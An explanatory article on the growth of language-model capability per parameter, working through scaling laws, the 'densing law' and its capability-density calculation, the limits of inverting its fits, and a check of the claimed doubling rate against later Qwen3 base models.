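# How fast language models gain capability per parameter

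## What does it mean to say that models gain capability per parameter?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers usually state its size as its number of parameters, the numerical weights that make up the model and that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters ("175B"). Models gain capability per parameter when newer ones get the same score with fewer parameters, or a better score with the same number. Since GPT-3, the number of parameters needed for a given test score has fallen steeply. In early 2022, only models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters could correctly answer more than 60% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, according to *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred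 AI (Stanford HAI).

People who run or buy models can use the speed of that growth to estimate how soon a smaller model will match today's performance. Smaller models train faster, answer faster and use less energy, as Scientific American noted in its coverage of the Stanford figures. The speed also matters to regulators, because it is hard to limit who has a capability once it fits into a small model. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed models by less than a year, and this changes the risks.

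### Parameters, tokens and training

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. The result, called a base model, continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks, so most developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. Developers also train some recent models to write out long intermediate working before they answer, and sell these as reasoning models.

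Comparisons of models by size also depend on each model's stage of training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of open models and found that base models come close to the best tuned ones on a knowledge-heavy test but fall well short on competition mathematics and instruction following. Comparing an old base model with a new tuned one therefore partly measures the effect of tuning.

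Capability per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so the model has a total count (everything stored) and an active count (the part used for a given token). Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B stores about 31 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that such models do better than dense models with the same active count and worse than dense models with the same total. Qwen3 30B-A3B therefore looks ten times smaller than its rivals if only active parameters are counted, but unremarkable if all of them are.

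Quantization, by contrast, stores each weight in fewer bits without changing the number of parameters. At 16 bits, a parameter takes two bytes. The usual 4-bit formats average about 0.54 bytes per parameter, according to Epoch AI, so the weights of a 27B model shrink from 54 gigabytes to under 15. The quantized model may lose some quality, but it fits on much cheaper hardware.

### The tests

Capability here nearly always means a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Five of them come up again and again:

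- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects.
- MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, with more answer options and more questions that need reasoning.
- GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions on which a search engine is of little help.
- HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, marked by running the code.
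- LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer; the votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. It records what people prefer, which need not be what is correct.

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing top models as those models improve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the best MMLU scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the estimated level of human experts. At scores that high, the test hardly separates the strongest models. It can still separate small models that haven't reached those scores, which is one reason work on small models keeps using tests that are now too easy for the strongest ones.

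### The scaling law

Bigger models, and models trained on more text, predict better, and they do so regularly enough to fit a formula. The quantity in the formula is the loss, a penalty that is low when the model gave high probability to the token that actually came next:

loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to a set of trained models. The N term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss due to limited training data. If α is 0.3, making a model ten times larger halves the N term. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula in this form. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) adds a constant E for the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable.

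Many combinations of parameter count N and training tokens D give the same loss, so size alone doesn't determine how good a model is. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fit, from more than 400 models, to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. DeepMind's Gopher had 280B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters (70B) but 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat Gopher across a large range of tests because the computation was better divided.

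Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to run a model billions of times has reason to overtrain a small one, which means training it on far more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model costs less each time it runs.

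Overtraining can reduce the number of parameters needed only so far, because the N term remains however large D grows. With a fixed recipe, a model needs at least (a / target loss)^(1/α) parameters to reach a given target loss. To go below that minimum, a developer has to change the recipe (the quality of the text, the architecture, or the training method), which changes the constants.

Time does not appear in the formula. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put it there by replacing N with an effective size that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and D with effective data that grows in the same way. Computation is the product of size and data, so the two growth rates add up:

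1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)

where each T is a doubling time. Their well-known result, that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, is therefore not a rate per parameter. As long as data efficiency improves too, the doubling time for parameters must be longer. Steady exponential growth is also something they assumed when they built the model; variants in which progress changed the exponents instead fitted nearly as well.

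### Turning sizes and dates into a rate

Studies report their results as ratios, as months or as yearly multiples. Three conversions connect them:

halvings = log2(old size / new size)

doubling time = months elapsed / halvings

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time)

Suppose a 64B model reaches some score and an 8B model matches it 21 months later. The size has halved three times (64, 32, 16, 8), so capability per parameter has doubled three times, or once every 7 months. The yearly factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. If the same reduction had taken 10.5 months, the doubling time would be 3.5 months and the yearly factor about 10.8. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a difference of a few months in doubling time can mean a large difference in growth. After two years, a model would need about an eleventh of the original parameters to match the score with a 7-month doubling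 time, and less than a hundredth with a 3.5-month doubling time.

### Three ways of measuring

The simplest method is to fix a score and find the smallest model above it at different dates. Stanford HAI did this for a score of 60% on MMLU. The smallest such model was Google's PaLM, with 540B parameters, in 2022 and Phi-3-mini, with 3.8B, in 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction, or 7.2 halvings, in 24 months, which gives a doubling time of 3.4 months.

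The starting point looks wrong, however. Hoffmann and colleagues reported in March 2022 that Chinchilla, with 70B parameters, scored 67.5% on MMLU. Starting from Chinchilla, the parameter count falls 18-fold over 25 months, which gives a doubling time of about 6 months and lowers the yearly factor from about 12 to about 4. The method is easy to follow and uses real models at both ends, but the result depends entirely on those two models and the choice of threshold.

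Xiao and colleagues get around this by comparing every model with a family of reference models, which they train with a single recipe to measure how scores rise with size. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, and its capability density is its effective size divided by its actual size. A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3. To find the growth rate, they fit a line through the highest densities over time. The result is their "densing law", and Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months.

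Density lets one compare models that never had the same score. But the result depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, and Xiao and colleagues warn that other choices would change the rate. Strong models can also outscore every trained reference model, so calculating their density may require extrapolation. This is a concern because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's formula and found that its predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute of the models used to fit it.

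Both methods require parameter counts, which the companies at the frontier mostly don't disclose. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o has around 200B parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400B. For comparisons with the frontier, a safer measure is the lag, which is the number of months between a frontier model reaching a score and some restricted kind of model reaching it. Epoch AI found an average lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on one consumer graphics card. For open-weight models, it puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index, but that figure includes models of any size, so it doesn't measure capability per parameter.

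Lags and doubling times are easy to confuse because both are measured in months, but converting a lag into a doubling time requires knowing the difference in size between the models. If a small model trails the frontier model by 7 months and has a quarter of its parameters, the doubling time is 3.5 months. If it has half the parameters, the doubling time is 7 months.

### One surface, cut three ways

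The best available score can be pictured as a surface over two axes, model size and date, that rises along both. The grid below roughly sketches this surface, using MMLU-Pro scores (in per cent) that Epoch AI collected. Each cell shows the best score that any model of that size in the collection had reached by the end of the month.

| Parameters | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
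| Frontier (mostly unpublished) | 75 | 84 | 87 |
| 22–33B | 57 | 70 | 80 |
| 14–15B | 54 | 71 | 77 |
| 7–10B | 41 | 48 | 74 |

The fixed-score method follows a single score down and to the right, toward smaller models and later dates. Claude 3 Opus, whose size is unknown, reached a score of 70 in February 2024, followed by a 33B Qwen model in September, Microsoft's 15B Phi-4 in December, and an 8B model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 in May 2025. The doubling time is 2.5 months from the Qwen model to Phi-4, 6.3 months from Phi-4 to the 8B model, and 4.1 months over the whole stretch. These numbers are noisy, especially in the bottom row, where Epoch's collection has few models. The 8B model also reasons at length before it answers, so extra computation makes up for some of the reduction in parameters.

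The lag method measures the horizontal distance between two rows. At a score of 70, Claude 3 Opus and the 33B model are six and a half months apart. The density method uses only the reference family's curve of score against size, and looks up every model's score on that curve regardless of the model's date.

If the surface were a flat, tilted plane, a simple formula would relate the cuts. The doubling time would equal the gain from doubling a model's size divided by the monthly gain at constant size. If doubling the size adds 6 points and each month adds 2, a model half as large does equally well after three months. On a test where doubling the size adds only 3 points, the same monthly progress gives a doubling time of a month and a half. So a benchmark on which size matters little will show very fast growth per parameter, even if models are improving on it no faster than on other benchmarks.

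The real surface is not flat. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to the scores of open models, with the near-best score as a function of the logarithm of the parameter count and the release date. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the score attainable with 13B parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition math problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Dividing each rise (on the log-odds scale of their model) by the late-period effect of size gives about twice as many halvings of the parameter count on MATH as on MMLU-Pro. This comparison is rough because the effect of size changed over the period. On MMLU-Pro the effect was zero at the start of the data, so dividing by it cannot give the change in parameter count that an improvement is equivalent to.

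Efficiency measured in computation has the same problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the largest gains in training efficiency depend on scale, and that measured progress therefore varies with the amount of computation used and the older method chosen for comparison.

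## How is a model's capability density calculated?

To calculate a model's capability density, one needs a function f(N) for the score that a reference model with N parameters would get. Inverting f gives the model's effective size, so:

density = f⁻¹(score) / actual size

The function f, which relates a reference model's size to its benchmark score, is hard to estimate directly. Reference models as strong as today's best models would be very expensive to train. Small ones are cheap, but Xiao and colleagues found that most of theirs did no better than random guessing on the benchmarks, so the scores don't show how performance rises with size. They therefore use one fit to predict loss from size and another to predict score from loss, because loss keeps improving with size even in models too weak to answer the questions.

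*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta had already used this two-step idea to forecast the benchmark results of its 405B model. Meta based the forecast on small models trained with at most 10^22 floating-point operations, and the 405B model used nearly 4,000 times as many. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

### From size to loss

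Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters (0.005B to 0.8B), on 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 tokens per parameter. The shortest run of the smallest model therefore used about 52 million tokens, and the longest run of the largest used about 50 billion. To these runs they fitted the scaling law in its simple form:

loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

The loss in this formula covers only the answers to benchmark questions. The model gets the question as input, and the loss is −log P(answer | question).

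Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o write out reasoning for every test question, then measured the loss on the reasoning and the final answer together. They did not use the answer alone because, on a multiple-choice question, the loss on the text of the correct option doesn't account for the wrong options, and the loss on a single answer letter is unstable.

This makes the missing constant in the formula more important. A correct explanation can be phrased in many ways, so even an ideal model could not predict GPT-4o's wording exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the scaling law includes a constant, E, for this unavoidable loss, but the version used here does not. Within the range of the small models, the other terms can compensate for the omission. Far outside that range, the formula predicts that the loss keeps falling where the real loss would level off. It would then overestimate how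 well large reference models perform, and effective sizes would come out too small.

### From loss to score

For the second fit, Xiao and colleagues needed models that can actually answer the questions. They used ModelBest's MiniCPM-3 models, from 0.5B to tens of billions of parameters, including checkpoints saved partway through training. They measured both the loss and the score of each, and fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

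score = d + c / (1 + e^(−γ(loss − m)))

Here d is the floor, roughly the score from guessing, and d + c is the ceiling. The constant m is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and γ sets the steepness of the curve. γ has to be negative in the formula as written, because scores fall as loss rises.

To check the curve, the researchers fitted it only to models with fewer than 4B parameters and then predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. The predictions were good. But they used those two models' measured losses, so the check supports only the link from loss to score. It doesn't show that a formula fitted to models of at most 0.8B parameters gives the right loss for a 10B or 30B reference model.

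*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that scores are hard to predict because accuracy counts only the model's top choice, which weakens the relationship between loss and score.

### Running both steps backwards

To find an effective size, one starts with the score of the model under study and inverts the sigmoid:

loss = m − (1/γ) × ln(c / (score − d) − 1)

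This is the loss that a reference model would have if it got that score. The method doesn't require measuring the loss of the model under study, so a model that writes like GPT-4o gets no direct advantage, although GPT-4o's writing style can still distort the reference curve.

The loss formula has two unknowns, N and D, so the inversion also needs a fixed amount of training text, D₀. Xiao and colleagues use 1 trillion tokens by default. Then:

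effective size = (a / (loss − bD₀^(−β)))^(1/α)

The preprint does not give the fitted constants, so this example uses invented ones. N is in billions of parameters and D in trillions of tokens, with a = 0.4, α = 1/3, b = 0.2 and β = 0.3. At 1 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.2. The sigmoid has a floor of d = 0.25, with c = 0.70 (for a ceiling of 0.95), m = 0.4 and γ = −10.

Suppose a 4B model scores 65%:

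1. The score is 0.40 above the floor, and 0.70 / 0.40 − 1 = 0.75.
2. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.029 = 0.371.
3. Subtracting the data term leaves 0.171 for the size term.
4. The effective size is (0.4 / 0.171)³, or about 12.7B.
5. The density is 12.7 / 4, or about 3.2.

The same constants also show why the sigmoid is necessary. By these constants, the largest reference model would score 25.4% after its longest training run, compared with 25% for guessing.

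OpenBMB, the open-source group that worked with the Tsinghua team, has released the six reference models so that others can check or reuse the scale. Their model card, *DensingLaw-ScalingModels*, describes the first fit as loss against training computation (6ND). That would be a different calculation, because it treats a 1B model trained on 8 trillion tokens as equal to an 8B model trained on 1 trillion. The card's wording may be imprecise, since the preprint also plots loss against computation while its equations treat N and D as separate variables.

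### Where the inversion breaks down

The table continues the invented example. The last column shows what happens if the reference models get 10 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion.

| Score | Inferred loss | Effective size (1T tokens) | Density of a 4B model | Effective size (10T tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.400 | 8B | 2.0 | 2.4B |
| 65% | 0.371 | 12.7B | 3.2 | 3.2B |
| 70% | 0.341 | 22.7B | 5.7 | 4.6B |
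| 75% | 0.308 | 50B | 12.6 | 7.1B |
| 80% | 0.270 | 186B | 47 | 13.1B |
| 85% | 0.221 | 7,100B | 1,770 | 36B |
| 87% | 0.195 | none | none | 75B |

With 1 trillion tokens, going from 60% to 65% multiplies the effective size by 1.6. Going from 80% to 85% multiplies it by 38. Differentiating the two inverses shows where this comes from. For a small change in score, the proportional change in effective size per unit of score is:

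1 / (α × |γ| × c × p(1 − p) × (loss − bD₀^(−β)))

where p is the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that the score has covered. Two of the factors in the denominator can shrink towards zero.

One factor in the slope of score against model size is p(1 − p), which gets small near the top of the sigmoid. The curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in score implies a large change in size. This is easier to see with a steeper sigmoid. With γ at −30, growing a reference model from 8B to 12.7B parameters adds 14 points to its score, but growing it from 64B to 1,000B adds less than 3. The curve is also nearly flat near the floor, so a score slightly above guessing could belong to reference models of very different sizes.

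This is also why Meta's success in predicting ARC Challenge scores gives only limited support to the density calculation. Meta ran the two steps forwards, and on the flat part of a sigmoid an error in the loss hardly affects the predicted score. Calculating density means running the steps backwards, so on the flat part a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated loss.

The other factor is the gap between the inferred loss and the data term bD₀^(−β). Making a reference model larger doesn't reduce this term, which depends on the number of training tokens, D₀. As the inferred loss falls toward the data term, the effective size goes to infinity. In the example, this happens as the score approaches 86.7%. No reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could score higher, so a model that scores 87% has no effective size.

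This limit is always below the sigmoid's ceiling, because a score at the ceiling would need an infinitely negative loss and the data term is positive. Density is therefore undefined for scores between the limit and the ceiling. Training the reference models on more text raises the limit (to 91.7% in the example, with 10 trillion tokens) but doesn't remove it.

Xiao and colleagues report densities of about 3 for the best models in their preprint, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, so the calculation had not produced extreme values for these models. Those densities still imply reference models of about 27B and 12B parameters, which are 33 and 14 times as large as the biggest model they trained for the first fit. They also expect models to reach satisfactory scores on existing benchmarks soon and call for new benchmarks. Another reason to replace benchmarks early is that the formula makes density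 unreliable well before a benchmark is fully solved.

Even the middle of the curve is somewhat noisy. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that starting the same training from different random weights can change the loss by up to 4%. A 4% error in the reference curve would put the effective size for a score of 65% anywhere between 9.9B and 16.7B parameters. Fitting the curve to many runs should average out part of this noise.

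### What depends on the choices

The choice of reference token count affects the growth rate as well as the level. If the best 4B model improves from 65% to 80% in a year, then with the example's constants and 1 trillion reference tokens, its effective size grows 14.6-fold, doubling about every 3 months. With 10 trillion tokens, it grows 4.1-fold, doubling about every 6 months. With the real constants, the size of the effect depends on how close the evaluated models are to the limit, and the preprint alone doesn't give enough information to work that out.

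Training on 1 trillion tokens was close to normal when the series began. Llama-1, from February 2023, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. A model trained with the reference recipe on more than 1 trillion tokens would have a density above 1, so longer training counts as higher density. Using 1 trillion tokens as the reference also requires extrapolation, since the longest reference run used a twentieth of that amount.

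Xiao and colleagues use five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and HumanEval and MBPP (both sets of short programming problems). They do not explain in the preprint how they combine the five results into a single density, and the method could matter a great deal. Suppose a model scores 60% on one benchmark and 80% on another, and the invented curve applies to both. Averaging the scores first gives an effective size of 22.7B, while converting each score to a size and then averaging gives 97B.

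Xiao and colleagues prefer to use the scores in each developer's technical report. This saves a lot of computation and gives each model a score that its developer endorses. But developers can choose how to word the prompt and how many worked examples to show the model before each question. Xiao and colleagues' own settings range from no examples on HumanEval to five on MMLU, and they have the model reason step by step on three of the benchmarks. A favourable test set-up matters most for the strongest models. In the invented example, one extra point raises the effective size by 11% at a score of 65% and by 49% at a score of 80%.

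The comparison includes only base models because tuned models are harder to compare. Instruction-tuning data may contain material similar to the test questions, and the effect of tuning varies with the quality of the data and the algorithm. There is also no established scaling law for tuned models, so it is unclear how to build a reference curve for them. As a result, the densities don't describe the tuned and reasoning models that most people use. Base models may also have seen instruction data, because many developers now mix it into pre-training. Xiao and colleagues leave the resulting contamination to future work.

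For mixture-of-experts models, the denominator, actual size, also requires a choice between total and active parameters. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) argues more generally that parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a model needs to run. That also depends on the architecture and on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A model that needs fewer tokens for the same text does less computation.

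Their alternative is to measure how well a model compresses text, which follows directly from how well it predicts the next token, and divide by the logarithm of the computation per token. This uses no benchmark scores or reference models, so it removes both inversions and the limits described above. It still needs a correction, a fixed offset they choose so that models of different sizes in one series get nearly the same value. It also measures text prediction, which correlates with benchmark scores but is not equivalent to them.

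### Reference models trained on ModelBest's data

The reference models were trained on the same corpus as MiniCPM-3-4B, a model made by ModelBest, where several of the law's proposers work. ModelBest's models also have some of the highest densities. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a LessWrong post mainly about another method, calls the densing result suspicious, partly because its calibration relies on tiny in-house models. It also cites uncontrolled confounds but doesn't list them.

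The in-house corpus can't directly favour ModelBest, because the formula uses only a model's score and size. Two models with the same score and size get the same density, whoever made them. Among models of equal size, a higher score on a single benchmark always gives a higher density.

A reference corpus that is better or worse overall need not affect the growth rate. If it changes only the constant a, every effective size and density changes by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. The individual densities do change, so Llama-1's density, given as below 0.1, would be different with weaker reference data.

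The exponent α does matter, because it determines how much larger a reference model must be to get a better score. In the invented example, a 4B model that scores 65% has a density of 3.2 and an 8B model that scores 70% has a density of 2.8. If α were 1/4 instead of 1/3, with the same inferred losses, the 8B model would be the denser one. The growth rate would change too. This is a realistic concern, because *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds that the relationship between loss and size differs between model families. But it also finds that one family's scaling law can give accurate estimates for another in some cases, so a different reference family would not necessarily give very different results.

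The mix of subjects in the corpus can also affect measured density. If the corpus is rich in mathematics, the reference models will do well on MATH for their size, and every other model will look less dense on that benchmark. If anything, this would work against models trained on similar data, including ModelBest's own.

MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, whereas a 4B model trained by the reference recipe on 1 trillion tokens of the same corpus should have a density of 1. Because the reference models share that corpus, it can't explain the difference. The remaining explanations are longer training, differences in architecture or in the later stages of training, and errors in extrapolating from models of at most 0.8B. The published densities don't show how much each contributes. Repeating the calculation with reference models trained on an independent, public corpus would show how much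 the densities depend on ModelBest's data.

### The journal version

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in November 2025, with 51 models instead of the preprint's 29. In its account of the article, Tsinghua University gives the same ratio of sizes and mentions no change to the two fits, the benchmarks or the token count. It also states more explicitly the premise that models of different sizes, made by the same process and fully trained, should have the same density, which is 1 for the reference family.

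"Fully trained" matters because the curve assumes 1 trillion training tokens. The largest reference model the team actually trained used 50 billion, so with the invented constants its density would be only about 0.2.

The premise also conflicts with Xiao and colleagues' suggestion in the preprint that better data, algorithms and architectures increase the exponent α. A family whose exponent differs from the reference family's can't have the same density at every size. If its exponent is α′ and the data terms are equal, its density is proportional to N^(α′/α − 1). With a reference exponent of 1/3 and a newer family's exponent of 0.4, a model in the newer family would be about 1.6 times as dense as one a tenth its size, even though the same developer made both in the same way.

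## How fast does density double, and do later models keep to that rate?

Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open base models, beginning with Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023. They started there because most earlier open models could not get meaningful scores on their benchmarks. They then took the highest density that any model had reached by each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

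ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since Llama-1 came out, and A is the growth rate. The fitted value of A is about 0.0073, so the highest density doubles every ln(2) / 0.0073 days, or about 95 days (3.1 months). The highlights at the start of the preprint give 3.3 months. Rounding probably explains the difference, because the highlights give the slope as 0.007, which works out at 99 days. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, also differs slightly, at 0.912 in the text and 0.93 in the highlights.

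The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* has a slower rate. According to Tsinghua University, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, density grows about 11-fold a year, compared with about 14-fold at the earlier rate of doubling every 95 days.

The slower rate might mean that growth was already slowing. By September 2024, when ModelBest released MiniCPM-3-4B, the preprint's line had risen by 5.9 doublings. By April 2025, the journal's line had risen by 7.4. If both lines started from the same density, density doubled 1.5 times in the last seven and a half months, or once every five months. This is only weak evidence, because the journal version includes 22 more models, which could also have changed the earlier part of the line.

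### Checking the rate against individual models

From Llama-1 (below 0.1) to Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B (about 3), density rose at least 30-fold, or 4.9 doublings. Google released Gemma-2-9B 16 months after Llama-1, which gives a doubling time of at most 3.3 months. MiniCPM-3-4B came out about ten weeks later, which gives at most 3.7 months. If Llama-1's density was 0.05, the two figures become 2.7 and 3.1 months. These results agree with the fitted line, but that is expected because the line was fitted to data that included these models.

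Xiao and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on the density calculation. MiniCPM-2.4B, from February 1, 2024, matched or outperformed Mistral-7B, from September 27, 2023, with about 35% of the parameters. The parameter count therefore halved 1.5 times in 127 days, or once every 84 days, which is a little faster than the line.

One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, though, especially when the people proposing the rate choose the pair. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B came out ten weeks apart with about the same density, so a rate based on those two would be about zero. Over a few months, the differences in density between developers are as large as the increase from the trend.

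### What a line through the record-holders can show

The line describes only the highest density so far, so a new model affects it only by beating every earlier model. The fit therefore has far fewer than 29 independent points. If the 29 densities came in random order, about four would set a record on average. A strong upward trend would produce more records, but probably not 29.

The preprint gives no interval for the doubling time. If there were six records, the standard formula for the uncertainty of a slope, with an R² of 0.912, would give a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.5 months. If all 29 models counted as separate points, the interval would be 2.8 to 3.6 months. Neither interval would be quite right, because the formula assumes independent errors and each record has to be higher than the one before. The high R² is also less impressive than it looks, since a quantity that can only rise will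 usually fit a rising line fairly well.

The first and last records have the most influence on the slope. With six evenly spaced records, doubling the estimate of Llama-1's density alone would lengthen the doubling time from 3.1 to about 3.5 months. This sensitivity is a problem because the density calculation is least reliable for very weak and very strong models.

Records also rise because developers release more models. If each new model's density were a random draw from a fixed distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of two, the best of 29 models would still, on average, be about four times as dense as a typical one. That is much less than a 30-fold increase, so most of the growth must have another cause. But some of the measured growth could come from comparing a single early model with the best of many later ones.

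The line describes the densest models, not the average or most capable ones. Xiao and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models of its time but not among the densest. They attribute this to developers lacking the resources to fully optimize the training of such a large model.

Models released at about the same time can differ widely in capability per parameter. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that, in August 2026, Alibaba's 27B model was one point behind a new DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. The index combines many tests, which the company Artificial Analysis runs itself. The difference in size is almost six halvings, which would take about 21 months at one halving every 3.5 months, yet the two models were contemporaries. Measuring from the DeepSeek model would therefore inflate the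 growth rate, as measuring from PaLM instead of Chinchilla does.

### The claimed acceleration after ChatGPT

Xiao and colleagues also claim that density grew 50% faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For this comparison they included models as far back as GPT-3 and used only MMLU. The slope was about 0.0048 per day before ChatGPT and 0.0073 after it, so the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to 3.1.

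They suggest two causes. ChatGPT's success brought much more investment into language models, and good open models with only a few billion parameters let researchers with small computing clusters contribute. Both are plausible, but neither the timing nor the size of the change is well established. Few models before ChatGPT scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU (GPT-3 got 43.9%), so the effective sizes of these earlier models are uncertain. In the example with six records, the 95% interval around the later slope (0.0042 to 0.0104) includes the earlier slope. A gradual acceleration might fit the data as well as a break at ChatGPT's release.

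The comparison also uses only MMLU, so a change in how developers prepared models for multiple-choice exams would appear as a change in density. Tsinghua University repeats the claim of acceleration in its account of the journal version but doesn't give a new figure.

### Pruned and distilled models

One might expect the easiest way to a dense model to be shrinking a good large one. Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem to matter least. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Xiao and colleagues compared five models made with these methods against their originals:

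- Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which developers made from Llama-3.1-8B by pruning and distillation.
- Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, which Google distilled from Gemma-2-27B.

Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The other four had lost a larger share of their effective size than of their actual size. For example, if an 8B model has a density of 1.5, its effective size is 12B. A 4B version would need an effective size of 6B to be as dense. If the 4B version only does as well as a 5B reference model, its density is 1.25. It still takes less compute to run and may be the best model that fits on a given phone, but it doesn't improve capability per parameter.

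This result surprised the researchers, because removing the least useful parts should raise the average usefulness of what remains. They suggest that developers trained the small models too little after compressing them. The comparison can't confirm this, because it doesn't vary the amount of training. Five models from two families are also too few to show that compression generally lowers density, and one distilled model, Gemma-2-9B, is one of the two densest in the preprint.

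Developers have kept using distillation. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the company's small models learned from its large ones after pre-training. In early experiments, this gave better results than putting each small model through the full post-training procedure, and it took a tenth of the computing time. This doesn't conflict with the preprint's finding, because the preprint compared base models and so concerned a different use of distillation.

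### Later base models on the same benchmarks

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also allows a fairly direct test of the growth rate. Alibaba evaluated its new base models, its previous generation and several rivals. For MMLU, BBH, MATH and MBPP, it gave the models the same number of worked examples as Xiao and colleagues did. Alibaba was testing its own models, but it used the same prompts and scoring for the others.

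According to Alibaba, each dense Qwen3 model performs about as well as a Qwen2.5 model roughly twice its size. The pairs, with Qwen3 first, are 1.7B and 3B, 4B and 7B, 8B and 14B, 14B and 32B, and 32B and 72B. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and Qwen3 in late April 2025, a little over seven months later, so the pairs imply doubling times of six to nine months.

At 3.5 months per doubling, the size should have fallen by a factor of 4.2 instead, so Qwen3-8B should have matched Qwen2.5-32B. It scored higher on MATH (60.8% against 57.7%) but lower on MMLU (76.9% against 83.3%), BBH (78.4% against 84.5%) and MBPP (69.8% against 73.6%).

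The table below breaks this down by benchmark for two older models, Meta's Llama-3-8B from April 2024 and Qwen2.5-14B. The matching sizes are interpolated between neighbouring Qwen3 models on a logarithmic size scale.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 size that matches Llama-3-8B | Doubling time | Qwen3 size that matches Qwen2.5-14B | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.4B | 7.0 months | 11.6B | 27 months |
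| BBH | 2.0B | 6.1 months | 7.8B | 8.6 months |
| MBPP | 1.2B | 4.4 months | 6.6B | 6.7 months |
| MATH | under 0.6B | under 3.3 months | 4.7B | 4.6 months |

Density keeps to the published doubling rate only on MATH, starting from Llama-3-8B. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6B parameters, scores 32.4% on MATH, while Llama-3-8B scores 20.5%. Progress on MMLU is much slower, but the doubling time of 27 months is unreliable because it would have been 16 months if Qwen2.5-14B had scored one point lower.

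The ordering of the benchmarks fits how Alibaba trained the models. After a general stage of more than 30 trillion tokens, it trained them on about 5 trillion more, with a larger share of science, programming, reasoning and synthetic text. The second stage would help more with competition mathematics than with a broad exam that rewards knowing many facts. It also makes it unclear how much of the improvement is preparation for the tests.

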